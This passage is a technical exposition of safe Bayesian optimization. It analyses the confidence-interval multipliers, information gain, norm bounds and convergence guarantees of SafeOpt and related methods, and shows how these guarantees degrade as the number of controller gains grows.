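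The estimate at x₀ is thus typically 5.8 standard deviations too high, while the fixed-design interval for B = 1 and δ = 0.01 extends only 4.0. The interval therefore misses the true value in nearly every run and makes x₀ look safer than it is. If the engineer had tossed a coin to decide which inputs to repeat, the same interval would have contained the true value with probability at least 99 percent.

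With m inputs instead of 400, the average error is 0.29√m standard deviations. Since the m inputs are independent directions, the error from letting noise guide the trials can grow with the square root of the number of directions the trials resolve, which rises quickly with input dimension.

### The interval for adaptive sampling

The proof of a valid multiplier starts from an inequality that holds for every sequence of inputs and every sequence of noise terms:

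|g(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ (B + √(N_t/λ)) σ_t(x), where N_t = εᵀK_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ε.

N_t is the part of the squared noise that the model could fit as if it were signal. It weights the squared noise in a direction with eigenvalue μ by μ/(μ + λ), the same weight as in the effective dimension. For a fixed design, the expected value of N_t would be at most R² times the effective dimension. With adaptive trials, that calculation fails because the matrix K_t depends on the noise.

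A martingale argument gets round the difficulty. Abbasi-Yadkori developed the approach for linear models with Pál and Szepesvári in 2011, and his doctoral thesis contains a version for kernels. In outline, take any function h and define

W_t(h) = exp( Σ [h(x_s)ε_s/R − h(x_s)²/2] ), summing over the trials s = 1, …, t.

W_t(h) is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the noise in each trial after seeing the input. The noise has mean zero and arrives after x_s is chosen, so the gambler cannot expect to make money, no matter how x_s depends on earlier noise. The expected value of W_t(h) therefore never rises.

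Next, average W_t(h) over random functions h from a Gaussian process with kernel k/λ. The average has a closed form, exp(N_t/(2R²)) / √det(I + K_t/λ). It also starts at 1 and never rises in expectation. Ville's inequality, a standard result about such processes, gives a probability of at most δ that it ever exceeds 1/δ. Taking logarithms, we get a bound that holds in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

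N_t ≤ R² (ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Inserting this into the first inequality gives the multiplier

β_t = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The log determinant is twice the information gain of the trials so far. It appears in the confidence interval because the proof has to cover every function h that the noise might resemble, and more of these functions are distinguishable when the trials resolve more directions.

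In 2017 Chowdhury and Gopalan published a version that uses the maximum information gain instead:

β_t = B + R √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The first term accounts for the shape of the function and the second for the noise. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) call this bound the most commonly used in the analysis of SafeOpt-type algorithms. Bottero and colleagues use an equivalent formula, since ln(e/δ) = 1 + ln(1/δ).

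With λ = 1, 1,000 past trials and δ = 0.01, the linear cap limits the information gain γ to 347, so the multiplier is at most B + 26.5R. The noise term, 26.5R, is nearly nine times that of the fixed-design interval at a single input. With one or two controller gains and a smooth kernel, γ stays far below the cap. With many controller gains, γ approaches the cap, and the noise term grows like the square root of the number of trials, reaching 83R after 10,000. After only 30 trials, as in the quadrotor flights, the noise term is at most 5.7R in any dimension.

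The original SafeOpt analysis relied on a far looser 2009 result by Srinivas and colleagues, in which the multiplier for bounded noise is √(2B² + 300γ_t ln³(t/δ)). For the same 1,000 trials at the cap, with noise of at most 1, the multiplier is about 12,600.

### The choice of λ

Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula has no factor 1/√λ, and its proof requires λ to be at least 1. Engineers often set λ to the noise variance, which may be much smaller. With R = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, R/√λ is 1, so for B = 2 and δ = 0.05, an information gain of 50 requires a confidence interval multiplier of 12.3. The formula without the factor gives 3.0, but the theorem does not support that value because λ is below 1.

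A larger λ lowers the multiplier, but it also raises σ_t, because the model gives each measurement less weight. Consider an input that the engineer has measured once, with B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. After that single trial, the interval extends 0.57 to each side with λ = 0.01 and 1.64 with λ = 1. If she then makes 999 further trials at uncorrelated inputs, the interval at the first input extends 7.0 to each side with λ = 0.01 but only 3.3 with λ = 1. The further trials give no information about the first input, and the interval there grows only because the multiplier has to cover more directions. The version of SafeOpt that intersects each new interval with the old ones would keep the narrower interval, but the new one would not narrow it further.

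The best λ therefore rises with the number of trials. In 2023 Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu used a larger λ in this way to tighten the analysis of an algorithm that always tries the input with the highest upper bound. Fiedler and colleagues describe Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu's confidence interval as a rediscovery of the one in Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, which machine learning researchers had seldom used.

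### Computing the gain from the trials

The thesis version needs no bound on γ, because the engineer can compute ln det(I + K_t/λ) from the inputs she has tried. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe proposed a very similar data-dependent multiplier in 2021, starting from Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem. The two multipliers are equal for λ below 1, and Fiedler and colleagues expect any difference at larger λ to be negligible in practice. Safe exploration rarely involves enough trials for the computation needed to find the determinant to matter.

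Using the observed gain instead of the maximum gain can greatly reduce the multiplier. If all 1,000 trials repeat one input, with λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the observed gain is only 3.5 and the multiplier is B + 4.0R instead of B + 26.5R. A learner confined to a small certified set also gets a smaller multiplier, but the reduction shrinks as the set grows. Each extension adds inputs that are weakly correlated with the earlier ones, and trials there raise the observed gain. There are more such inputs in higher dimensions.

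In 2024 Flynn and Reeb derived narrower confidence intervals for adaptive trials. At each input, they solve a convex optimization problem to find the highest and lowest values consistent with the data, the norm bound and a martingale bound on the noise, rather than applying the general inequality. They proved that these intervals are never wider than the earlier ones, though their worst-case guarantee grows at the same rate.

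### Whether the interval needs the information gain

Vakili and colleagues emphasize that their fixed-design interval is very different from Chowdhury and Gopalan's. It is narrower, but it holds only at a single input and only for inputs independent of the noise, so neither theorem implies the other. The restriction to a single input matters little, as the grid calculation shows. The paper left open whether one could drop the independence requirement without widening the interval by a factor of order √γ, and Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi then posed this as an open problem at COLT 2021, a conference on learning theory.

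Lattimore gave a largely negative answer in 2023. He proved that, in general, the adaptive interval cannot be improved in a continuous-time version of the problem, where noise accumulates gradually and the learner can change its input at any moment. He also reported numerical evidence that the same is true for separate trials. Janz and colleagues cite his result as showing that the width's dependence on information gain cannot be removed in general.

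Lattimore's result concerns the worst case over ways of choosing inputs. SafeOpt's rule was not designed to bias the estimate at x₀, as the engineer's rule in the example with 400 inputs might have been. A narrower interval might be valid for SafeOpt, but a proof would have to use the details of how it selects its trials.

The random-draw assumption avoids the problem altogether. If the function is a draw from the Gaussian process, then given the data its value at x is exactly normal with mean μ_t(x) and standard deviation σ_t(x), however the engineer chose her inputs. Srinivas and colleagues then need only to cover every point of a grid D in every round, which gives the multiplier

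β_t = √(2 ln(|D|π²t²/(6δ))).

With 100 values per axis, δ = 0.01 and t = 1,000, the multiplier on the standard deviation is 7.5 for two controller gains, 9.6 for six and 14.9 for twenty, and its formula contains neither γ nor B. This does not contradict the example, because the guarantee averages over functions, and a function that is zero at 400 uncorrelated inputs is an extremely unlikely draw. An engineer with one particular robot can trust the narrower interval only as much as the claim that the robot's safety function is a typical draw.

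### The norm bound also grows with dimension

Dimension can also widen the interval through B, even with very little noise. For a function of the form g₁(x₁)·g₂(x₂)···g_d(x_d) under a product kernel such as the SE kernel, the norms of the factors multiply. If each factor has norm 1.2, the function has norm 1.4 in two dimensions, 6.2 in ten and 38 in twenty. With R = 1, a norm of 38 is more than information gain can contribute after 1,000 trials.

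A factor of 1.2 per coordinate is reasonable, since under the one-dimensional kernel exp(−r/l), the constant function 1 has norm 1.22 on an interval one lengthscale long. A coordinate that has no effect on safety can therefore still raise the norm, because the kernel is built for functions that vary along it.

The effect does not depend on the product form. Suppose the safety margin is 1 at every point of the earlier quadrotor lattice, which has 25 points for two gains and 15,625 for six. Under the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, the function's norm must then be at least 4.7 with two gains and about 95 with six, because values at distant points are almost uncorrelated and each point adds nearly 1 to the squared norm.

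Some functions have a small norm regardless of the input dimension. For example, the single bump k(·, x₀) always has norm 1, but it is close to zero over nearly all of a large cube. An engineer can also choose a nonzero prior mean, so that B bounds only the function's deviation from that mean. This helps if she can predict the general level of the safety margin before the first trial.

The engineer still needs a number for B, the upper bound on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues review the known formulas for the norm and find none that turns realistic prior knowledge into such a bound. Some express the norm as a penalty on high frequencies, which helps intuition but doesn't give a number. Others approximate it from function values at finitely many inputs, which yields only lower bounds and requires exact values that the engineer doesn't have. Choosing a very large B doesn't solve this either,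 because the confidence intervals may become so wide that the certified set never expands.

### What implementations use

Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that computed its multiplier from a valid theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a constant value of 2 instead, and later robotics papers used 3 or 4. A constant may work well on a particular robot, but it doesn't guarantee safety, and engineers cannot tune it by trial and error when every trial must be safe.

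To measure how often a multiplier of 2 fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one variable with norm 10 under the SE kernel. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets, each with 100 inputs placed uniformly at random and noise of variance 0.01, and checked on a fine grid whether the interval contained the whole function. It failed in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets on average, with a standard deviation across functions of 3,882. In the preprint, the functions' domain is −2 to 2 but the data lie between 0 and 1, so some failures could be far from any data. The journal version gives the domain as 0 to 1 and reports the same counts.

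A standard deviation that large means that the intervals missed some functions in most data sets and almost never missed others. The noise had the same distribution throughout, so the difference must come from the functions. The more likely cause of the failures is the use of a multiplier of 2 where the norm alone requires 10. Adaptive sampling cannot explain them, because the inputs were random.

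They also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function, starting from random safe inputs. The safety threshold was the function's mean minus 0.2 of its standard deviation, and the Lipschitz constant was 10 percent above the steepest slope they found. At least one unsafe input was tried in 2,862 runs when the multiplier was fixed at 2. When they instead computed the multiplier from the observed log determinant, using the true norm and δ = 0.01, no run tried an unsafe input. With B set to 2.5, well below the true norm, 1,338 runs did, more than thirteen times the rate that δ permits. All these tests used a single input dimension, so they do not measure how the failure rate changes with d.

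### Certifying safety without the multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on B at all. Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a Lipschitz constant L for the safety function and a limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring y at x, it certifies every x′ with

y − E − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0.

The guarantee follows directly because the true value at x is at least y − E and the function can fall by at most L times the distance from x. It is therefore deterministic and makes no assumption about the kernel. The Gaussian process only guides the choice of the next trial within the certified set, so the engineer can adjust β_t without affecting safety. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) presents the same case to control engineers, who often have experience with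 such slope limits.

For a given L, the certified distance around a trial is (y − E)/L, which does not depend on γ, B, the number of gains, or the number of earlier trials. L may rise with dimension, but slowly, because a function whose slope along each axis is at most 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most √d, or about 4.5 for twenty gains.

The method has its own drawbacks. Normal noise has no finite limit E, so the engineer must either know that her sensor's error is bounded or accept some chance of a larger error. SafeOpt's exploration theorem no longer applies, because its proof relies on the Gaussian process determining the certified set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, although they saw none in their experiments. L must also come from prior knowledge, because estimating it would require trials that are already safe.

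Two more recent proposals keep a statistical interval but replace the martingale argument with random sampling. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, assume that the engineer knows the function's norm and can draw samples from the noise distribution. In each round s, their algorithm draws a set of noise samples and takes the largest absolute value as a bound b_s. The multiplier becomes

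β_t = B + √(Λ_t/λ) · √(b₁² + … + b_t²),

where Λ_t is the largest eigenvalue of K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ and is always below 1. The expression comes from bounding N_t by Λ_t times the total squared noise.

The formula contains no γ, but the interval it gives can still be wide. Unless the bounds b_s shrink, the noise term grows at least as fast as √t, which is how fast the information-gain term grows when γ is at its linear cap. For normal noise, λ = 1 and 1,000 uncorrelated trials, their settings give a noise term of about 65R, more than twice the 26.5R from Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula. Because of this growth, they also cannot prove in general that the algorithm finishes in finite time.

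The advantage is that the noise need not be sub-Gaussian. In a one-dimensional test with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the input, their algorithm stayed safe, while an algorithm with a standard interval tried an unsafe input. The standard interval used R = 0.00001, far below the actual noise, so the test shows the danger of a wrong noise model more than a weakness in the formula. They also tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm over 200 trials without a safety violation.

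In April 2026, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues removed the norm bound as well in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. Their method draws whole random functions that agree with the measurements up to sampled noise, and the interval at each input runs from the lowest sampled value to the highest. The interval has no multiplier, and the method can handle functions with jumps. In place of the norm bound, the engineer must assume that, given the data, the unknown function follows the same distribution as the sampled ones. The guarantee is therefore again an average over functions, and it depends on a sampling model that need not match the exact Bayesian posterior.

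Input dimension still matters because the method evaluates its functions on a grid. The standard theorem sets the number of samples according to the number of interval endpoints, two for each grid point and function. For one function on 1,000 points, with a failure probability of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.999, it requires 21,338 sampled functions. Tokmak and colleagues reduce this by counting how many samples touch the edge of the interval. In the same example, 674 samples were enough for the final interval, and the search for that number used 1,877 in total. The sample count then depends less on grid size, but each sampled function still needs a value at every grid point. A grid with 101 values per axis has 10,201 points for two gains and about a trillion for six.

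They tested the method on a real pendulum, tuning two gains on such a grid of 10,201 points. In 20 trials it found a controller with much smaller oscillations, and no trial was unsafe. The theorem applies to each trial separately, with a failure probability of up to 0.1, so it alone would not make 20 safe trials in a row likely.

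## How many evaluations the guarantees need

A valid interval keeps the engineer safe but doesn't show how long the search will take. SafeOpt finishes exploring once the confidence width at every candidate is below the accuracy ε, so its convergence proof has to limit how long widths can stay large. Information gain provides this limit, because a trial at an uncertain input gains a lot of information and T trials together can gain at most γ_T.

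### From information to confidence width

Just before trial t, the posterior variance at the chosen input is v_t = σ_{t−1}(x_t)². The trial adds ½ ln(1 + v_t/λ) to the information gain. Because k(x, x) = 1, the variance lies between 0 and 1, and on that range

v ≤ ln(1 + v/λ) / ln(1 + 1/λ).

The two sides are equal at v = 0 and v = 1. In between, the right side is larger because a logarithm curves downward. Adding up the inequality over all T trials gives the variance-sum lemma:

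v₁ + … + v_T ≤ 2γ_T / ln(1 + 1/λ).

The lemma also holds with the information gain of the actual trials in place of γ_T. With λ = 0.01, if 1,000 trials all use the same input, the variances sum to 1.07 and the bound is 2.5. If the 1,000 inputs are uncorrelated, the sum and the bound are both 1,000.

The confidence width at the chosen input is 2β_tσ_{t−1}(x_t), and the multiplier β_t never decreases. The squared widths at the tested inputs therefore sum to at most Cβ_T²γ_T, where C = 8/ln(1 + 1/λ). C is 11.5 for λ = 1 and 1.7 for λ = 0.01.

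The next step uses SafeOpt's selection rule. Suppose the certified set stays the same for T trials. No new candidates appear, and no interval grows, because SafeOpt intersects each new interval with the old ones. Since the engineer always tests the widest candidate, the tested widths never increase from one trial to the next. The last one is the smallest, so T times its square is at most the whole sum:

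largest remaining width ≤ β_T √(Cγ_T/T).

This bound equals 2β_T times the square root of the ratio of γ_T to its cap, (T/2) ln(1 + 1/λ), which grows linearly with T. If the multiplier β_T is fixed, the bound guarantees a width of a tenth of the initial value only when γ_T is at most 1 percent of the cap. In the quadrotor example with six controller gains, the maximum information gain after 1,000 trials is at least 99 percent of the cap, so the bound is at least 99.5 percent of 2β_T, the width at an input that the learner knows nothing about.

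The lemma also applies to algorithms that don't choose inputs by width. The algorithm of Bottero and colleagues chooses the input that gives the most information about whether another input is safe. They prove that this information is at most the posterior variance at the tested input divided by the noise variance. By the lemma, its total over T trials is at most a constant times γ_T, so its average per trial falls at least as fast as γ_T/T.

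### SafeOpt's convergence theorem

Let |R| be the number of grid points that a learner could certify from the starting set if it knew the safety function exactly. SafeOpt's theorem concerns the smallest T for which

T/(β_T²γ_T) ≥ C(|R| + 1)/ε².

With probability at least 1 − δ, no trial is unsafe. From trial T onward, the certified setting with the highest lower bound on performance is within ε of the best in the reachable safe set. In the version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, each trial measures performance and q safety functions, so γ is computed for (q + 1)T measurements instead of T. For a Matérn kernel and a single safety function, this raises γ by a factor of less than two.

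The proof divides the search into waiting periods, during which the certified set stays the same. The width bound applies within each period, so after some number N of trials every candidate has width at most ε. Suppose that after these N trials an input x is still outside the certified set, although knowing g to accuracy ε would be enough to certify it. Then some certified input z satisfies g(z) − ε − L‖x − z‖ ≥ 0. The upper bound at z is at least g(z), so SafeOpt counts z as an expander. As a candidate, z has width at most ε, so its lower bound is at least g(z) − ε. This is high enough to certify x, which contradicts the assumption.

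Each waiting period therefore adds at least one grid point to the safe set or ends the exploration. If the intervals are valid, only the |R| reachable points can be certified as safe, so the set can grow at most |R| times. One more period, in which the set does not grow, reduces the width at the possible maximizers to ε, which gives the factor |R| + 1.

On a grid, |R| grows exponentially with the input dimension d. With 100 values per axis and half of each axis reachable, |R| is 50^d. That is 2,500 points for two controller gains and 15.6 billion for six.

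Even with two gains, the theorem requires very many trials. For 2,500 reachable points, B = 2, noise with sub-Gaussian parameter 0.1, λ = 1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, and counting only the safety function, it would require 178 million trials even if information gain grew as slowly as it does for a single repeated input. An engineer could get the same accuracy and failure probability with 262,500 trials by ignoring the kernel, measuring each reachable point 105 times, averaging the results and extending the safe set with the Lipschitz constant. The quadrotor search found a good controller in 30 flights, so the theorem shows that SafeOpt finishes but gives little information about how quickly.

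### Removing the grid

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, prove a bound for continuous domains that doesn't contain |R|. They consider robots with known dynamics in an unknown environment, such as a car that has to find the obstacles. The car cannot jump to the most uncertain state, so their rule is more flexible than SafeOpt's and allows a measurement at any certified state whose width is at least ε. The search ends when no such state is left.

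Their proof counts all trials at once instead of dividing them into waiting periods. Each trial adds at least ε² to the sum of squared widths, and the sum is at most Cβ_T²γ_T. The number of trials T therefore satisfies

T/(β_T²γ_T) ≤ C/ε².

In the example with two gains, and with the same slow growth of information gain, the limit falls from 178 million trials to about 37,000.

When the search ends, the safety function is known to accuracy ε throughout the certified set. The set therefore contains every point that can be reached from a certified starting point along a continuous path where the true safety margin is always at least ε. If such a path left the set, the lower bound at the exit point would be zero. The width there is below ε, so the upper bound and the true margin would also be below ε, which contradicts the choice of path.

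The same count works for SafeOpt on a grid. At most Cβ_T²γ_T/ε² trials have a width of at least ε. In any other round, every candidate's width is already below ε, so the certified set grows at the next update unless exploration has finished. The set can grow at most |R| times, so these rounds add |R| to the count instead of multiplying it. The added |R| disappears if the engineer keeps updating the certified set before each trial until the set stops growing. The factor of |R| in the original theorem therefore comes from the proof, which bounds each waiting period using the information gain of the whole search.

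Without |R|, the guarantee still depends on the input dimension through γ_T and β_T. The learner also needs more computation, because it must find a sufficiently uncertain point in a continuous d-dimensional set.

### When the bound shrinks under a Matérn kernel

The bound of Prajapat and colleagues requires β_T²γ_T to grow more slowly than T. They call this assumption "not restrictive" and say it holds for common kernels, including Matérn kernels whose eigenvalues decay fast enough. The required decay rate depends on the input dimension.

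With the multiplier for adaptive trials, β_T grows like √γ_T, so the width bound is of order γ_T/√T. For a Matérn kernel, γ_T is of order T^(d/(2ν+d)), which makes the width bound of order

T^(−(2ν−d)/(2(2ν+d))).

The bound tends to zero only if d < 2ν. Functions with a finite norm have smoothness ν + d/2, so this condition means their smoothness must exceed d. When it holds, solving for T gives on the order of (1/ε)^p evaluations for accuracy ε, where p = 2(2ν+d)/(2ν−d). The quadrotor's kernel has ν = 3/2, so p is 4 for one gain and 10 for two. For three or more gains, the bound doesn't shrink.

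The condition is less strict when the multiplier is fixed by hand, or under the random-draw assumption, where it grows only by a logarithmic factor. The width bound is then of order √(γ_T/T), which tends to zero in every dimension, and p = 2 + d/ν.

Under the norm assumption, the larger λ that Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu used also removes the condition d < 2ν. For λ of at least 1, β_T² times the sum of the variances is of order

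B²λγ + γ²,

where γ is the maximum gain at that λ and is of order (T/λ)^(d/(2ν+d)). Setting λ equal to γ makes the total of order T^(d/(ν+d)), which grows more slowly than T for every d. The engineer can choose λ before the first trial from the accuracy she wants. The resulting exponent is p = 2 + 2d/ν.

The table gives p for a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2.

| Input dimension d | Adaptive multiplier, fixed λ | Adaptive multiplier, λ chosen for the accuracy | Multiplier that does not grow |
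|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | no guarantee | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | no guarantee | 10 | 6 |

Halving ε multiplies the number of evaluations by 2^p. With a fixed λ, this factor is 8 for one input, about 25 for two, 256 for three and about 262,000 for four. With a multiplier that doesn't grow, it is only 16 for five inputs and 64 for ten.

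All these figures are upper bounds. From five inputs onward, the bound with fixed λ no longer guarantees that the widths shrink, but this doesn't show that SafeOpt would fail. A different λ restores the guarantee for the same functions (next column). Only a lower bound could show that a search needs this many trials.

The missing guarantee also concerns continuous domains. On a fixed grid of m points, γ_T is at most (m/2) ln(1 + T/(λm)), which grows only logarithmically with T, so SafeOpt's theorem always gives a finite number of trials. However, that number depends on the grid's size, and a grid over five controller gains with 100 values each has ten billion points.

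### The squared exponential kernel

Under the SE kernel, γ_T grows like a power of log T, so the width bound tends to zero in every dimension. Apart from factors of log log, accuracy ε needs a number of evaluations of order

(1/ε)² (log(1/ε))^(2(d+1))

with the adaptive multiplier, and the exponent of the logarithm is d + 1 if the multiplier doesn't grow. The power of 1/ε is 2 in every dimension, as it is for estimating a single number by averaging. The dimension appears only in the exponent of the logarithm, but its effect there can be large. Going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 doubles log(1/ε). With the adaptive multiplier, if the rate already applies at that accuracy, the logarithmic factor alone rises 64-fold for two inputs and 16,384-fold for six.

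The rate omits constants that depend on d, but the solvable example gives actual numbers for normally distributed inputs, about a million random trials and λ = 1. The lemma turns the example's bound on the average information gain into a bound on the root mean square of σ at the tested inputs over the trials. The last column multiplies that bound by 2β, where β is computed from the observed gain with B = 1, a noise parameter of 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

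| Input dimension d | Average gain at most | Typical σ at most | Typical width at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 0.014 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 418 | 0.034 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 18,600 | 0.23 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 305,000 | 0.92 | 145 |

The norm bound B = 1 confines the function to values between −1 and 1, an interval of length 2. With one or two inputs, a million trials guarantee a much narrower interval. With five inputs, they reduce σ to less than a quarter of its initial value, but the multiplier rises to about 20, so the guaranteed width is larger than 2 and therefore not useful. With ten inputs, σ itself hardly falls.

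### Learning how a system moves

In safe reinforcement learning, the learner often doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. The unknown function then predicts the next state from the current state and the action, which raises the input dimension d because it counts the coordinates of both. Even a pendulum with an angle, an angular speed and a motor torque has d = 3, and a cart that balances a pole has d = 5, from four state coordinates and one force.

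Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this problem for a robot that learns in episodes of H steps. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is safe if its expected total cost per episode stays below a limit, so a single episode may exceed the limit. The learner draws many possible models of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly stricter limit in all of them. The policy must also visit states and actions where the model is uncertain enough. When no safe policy visits such states and actions, exploration ends, and the learner adopts the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

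Their theorem assumes that γ_N³ grows more slowly than the number of measurements N. For a fixed episode length, it guarantees that exploration ends by the first episode n that satisfies

n ≥ C′γ_{nH}³/ε²,

where C′ is a constant that depends on the problem. The final policy then earns within ε of the best policy in a slightly stricter safe set that is connected to the initial safe policies.

A rough count explains why γ appears cubed. In SafeOpt's case, a width of ε means σ is of order ε/β, so the number of trials is of order β²γ/ε², or γ²/ε² because β² is of order γ. The reinforcement learner also requires an uncertainty of order ε/β, but it checks this in its own model. The real system may visit other states, where the uncertainty may be lower by another factor of β. The number of episodes is then of order β⁴γ/ε², or γ³/ε².

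For Matérn kernels, the assumption about γ_N³ means d < ν, which halves the limit on d compared with d < 2ν. This requires ν > 3 for a pendulum and ν > 5 for a cart-pole. With ν = 5/2, the theorem covers at most one state coordinate and one action. The number of episodes is then of order (1/ε)^14, compared with (1/ε)^4.7 for a safe search over two controller gains with the same kernel. The SE kernel satisfies the assumption in every dimension.

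Vignola and colleagues describe their assumptions as standard and cite those of ActSafe, an algorithm introduced in 2025 by As and colleagues. Like Vignola and colleagues' newer algorithm, ActSafe learns a model of the dynamics and tightens the safety constraint to allow for uncertainty. ActSafe explores for a number of episodes before it pursues reward, and its guarantee applies to the policy it finally chooses. The newer algorithm pursues reward from the start, as long as the policy with the highest predicted reward also provides enough information.

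As dimension grows, the new method needs more computation as well as more trials. At least one sampled model must be close to the true dynamics everywhere, and the number of samples the theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates. With B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires more than 240 samples for two coordinates and more than 13,000 for four, before counting those needed for a close match. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice. They assume Gaussian noise, and say that for other sub-Gaussian noise the required number of episodes would grow exponentially with episode length.

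### States without a limit

Gaussian noise can also push a system arbitrarily far, so the state space is unbounded and inputs can be so far apart that their values are uncorrelated. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* that γ_T then equals its upper limit, which is linear in T, for both the SE and Matérn kernels. The growth rates for a bounded cube no longer apply, and any guarantee that needs γ_T to grow more slowly than T fails, even for a single state coordinate.

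Vignola and colleagues avoid this by passing states and actions through a bounded function before applying the kernel. The information gain then behaves as it does on a bounded set. The method assumes, however, that the unknown part of the dynamics depends only on the transformed values. If the function maps distant states to nearby values, the model treats them as nearly the same state.

Flynn and colleagues instead show that the system is unlikely to move far from the origin. If the current state is bounded, the next one is a bounded prediction plus noise, so the probability that it lies far from the origin falls rapidly with distance. Repeating this argument over an episode shows that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, all visited states stay within a radius of order √(d log T). The constant in the proof is large, so with d = 3, noise and lengthscale of 1, and a million steps, the radius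 is about 1,170 lengthscales. A ball that size contains several billion cells one lengthscale across, so the maximum gain over it could still be close to the linear cap.

For this reason, their final bound uses the expected gain along the states the algorithm visits, which never grows faster than the maximum. In each episode, the algorithm draws one model from the posterior and follows the best policy for it. Its expected regret is of order H√(γT), apart from logarithmic factors, where γ is the expected gain. The average loss per step is of order H√(γ/T), which tends to zero for Matérn kernels in every dimension if the visited region is bounded. This is the same rate as for a multiplier that doesn't grow, and it relies on the same assumption that the unknown function is a random draw.

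Earlier bounds under the norm assumption depend more heavily on information gain. Flynn and colleagues list a bound by Kakade and colleagues (2020) of order Hγ_T√T, which again needs d < 2ν for the average loss to vanish. A bound by Curi and colleagues (2020) contains γ_T to the power (H + 1)/2, so the condition becomes Hd < 2ν. With ten steps per episode and ν = 5/2, this condition fails even for d = 1. None of these three regret bounds includes a safety constraint, so they describe only how quickly an unrestricted learner could improve.

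## How far from the data safety can be certified, and when expansion stops

The convergence theorems bound the number of trials, but they don't show where the certified set grows. That depends on the lower confidence bound at untried inputs, and on how quickly it falls with distance from the inputs already tried.

### Around one observation

Suppose the engineer has measured the safety margin at one input, without noise, and found the value m. The prior mean and the safety threshold are both zero. At another input, whose correlation with the first is ρ, the posterior mean is mρ and the posterior standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). The lower bound there is

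mρ − β√(1 − ρ²),

which is at least zero when ρ² ≥ β²/(β² + m²). For the SE kernel, ρ² = exp(−r²/l²) at distance r, so the observation certifies every input with

r ≤ l √(ln(1 + m²/β²)).

When β is much larger than m, this certified distance is about lm/β. For m = 1, the distance is 0.47l at β = 2 and 0.10l at β = 10. Because k(x, x) = 1, m is in units of the prior standard deviation.

Under the norm assumption m cannot exceed B, and β is at least B, so a single exact observation cannot certify any point more than l√(ln 2), or about 0.83l, away. Noise reduces this distance further. With λ = 0.01, a single measurement of 1 certifies no point once β exceeds 9.95.

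Rougher kernels give shorter distances. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, the observation with m = 1 certifies safety out to a distance of 0.32l at β = 2 and 0.06l at β = 10. For ν = 1/2, the distance is (l/2) ln(1 + m²/β²), which gives 0.11l at β = 2 and 0.005l at β = 10 for the same observation. Increasing β fivefold therefore divides the distance by about five for the smoother kernels and by 22 for the roughest.

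### From distance to volume

In d dimensions, the certified inputs form a ball whose volume is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. With l = 0.3 and m = 1, the radius is 0.142 for β = 2 and 0.030 for β = 10. The volume of the unit cube divided by the volume of one ball is the smallest number of balls that could cover the cube.

| Input dimension d | Balls needed at β = 2, at least | Balls needed at β = 10, at least |
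|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 17 |
| 2 | 16 | 356 |
| 5 | 3,324 | 7.9 million |
| 10 | 120 million | 680 trillion |

The larger multiplier shrinks the radius by a factor of 4.7, which multiplies the count by 22 in two dimensions and by 5.7 million in ten. A modest increase in β can therefore matter far more when there are many gains.

Typical distances also grow with dimension. Two points drawn at random from the unit cube lie about √(d/6) apart, because each coordinate contributes 1/6 to the average squared distance. This distance is 0.58 in two dimensions and 1.29 in ten, or about four and nine times the certified distance at β = 2. At these separations, the SE kernel with l = 0.3 gives correlations of 0.16 and 0.0001, so in ten dimensions an observation provides almost no information about a typical other setting.

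In high dimensions, most of the volume of the unit cube also lies near its faces. The share within 0.05 of a face is 1 − 0.9^d, which is 19 percent for two inputs, 65 percent for ten and 88 percent for twenty. Near a face, the engineer can place trials on only one side of a setting, so she has to extrapolate rather than interpolate. Similarly, if the certified set is a ball in ten dimensions, 65 percent of its volume lies in the outermost tenth of its radius, where the confidence intervals tend to be widest.

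The numbers in the table illustrate how volume grows, but they are not lower bounds on the number of trials, because a learner doesn't have to cover the cube. If the margin stayed at 1 and the engineer knew that the best setting lay in the opposite corner, she could reach it along the diagonal in 23 steps of 0.142, even in ten dimensions. Usually she doesn't know the direction, and the margin varies along the way.

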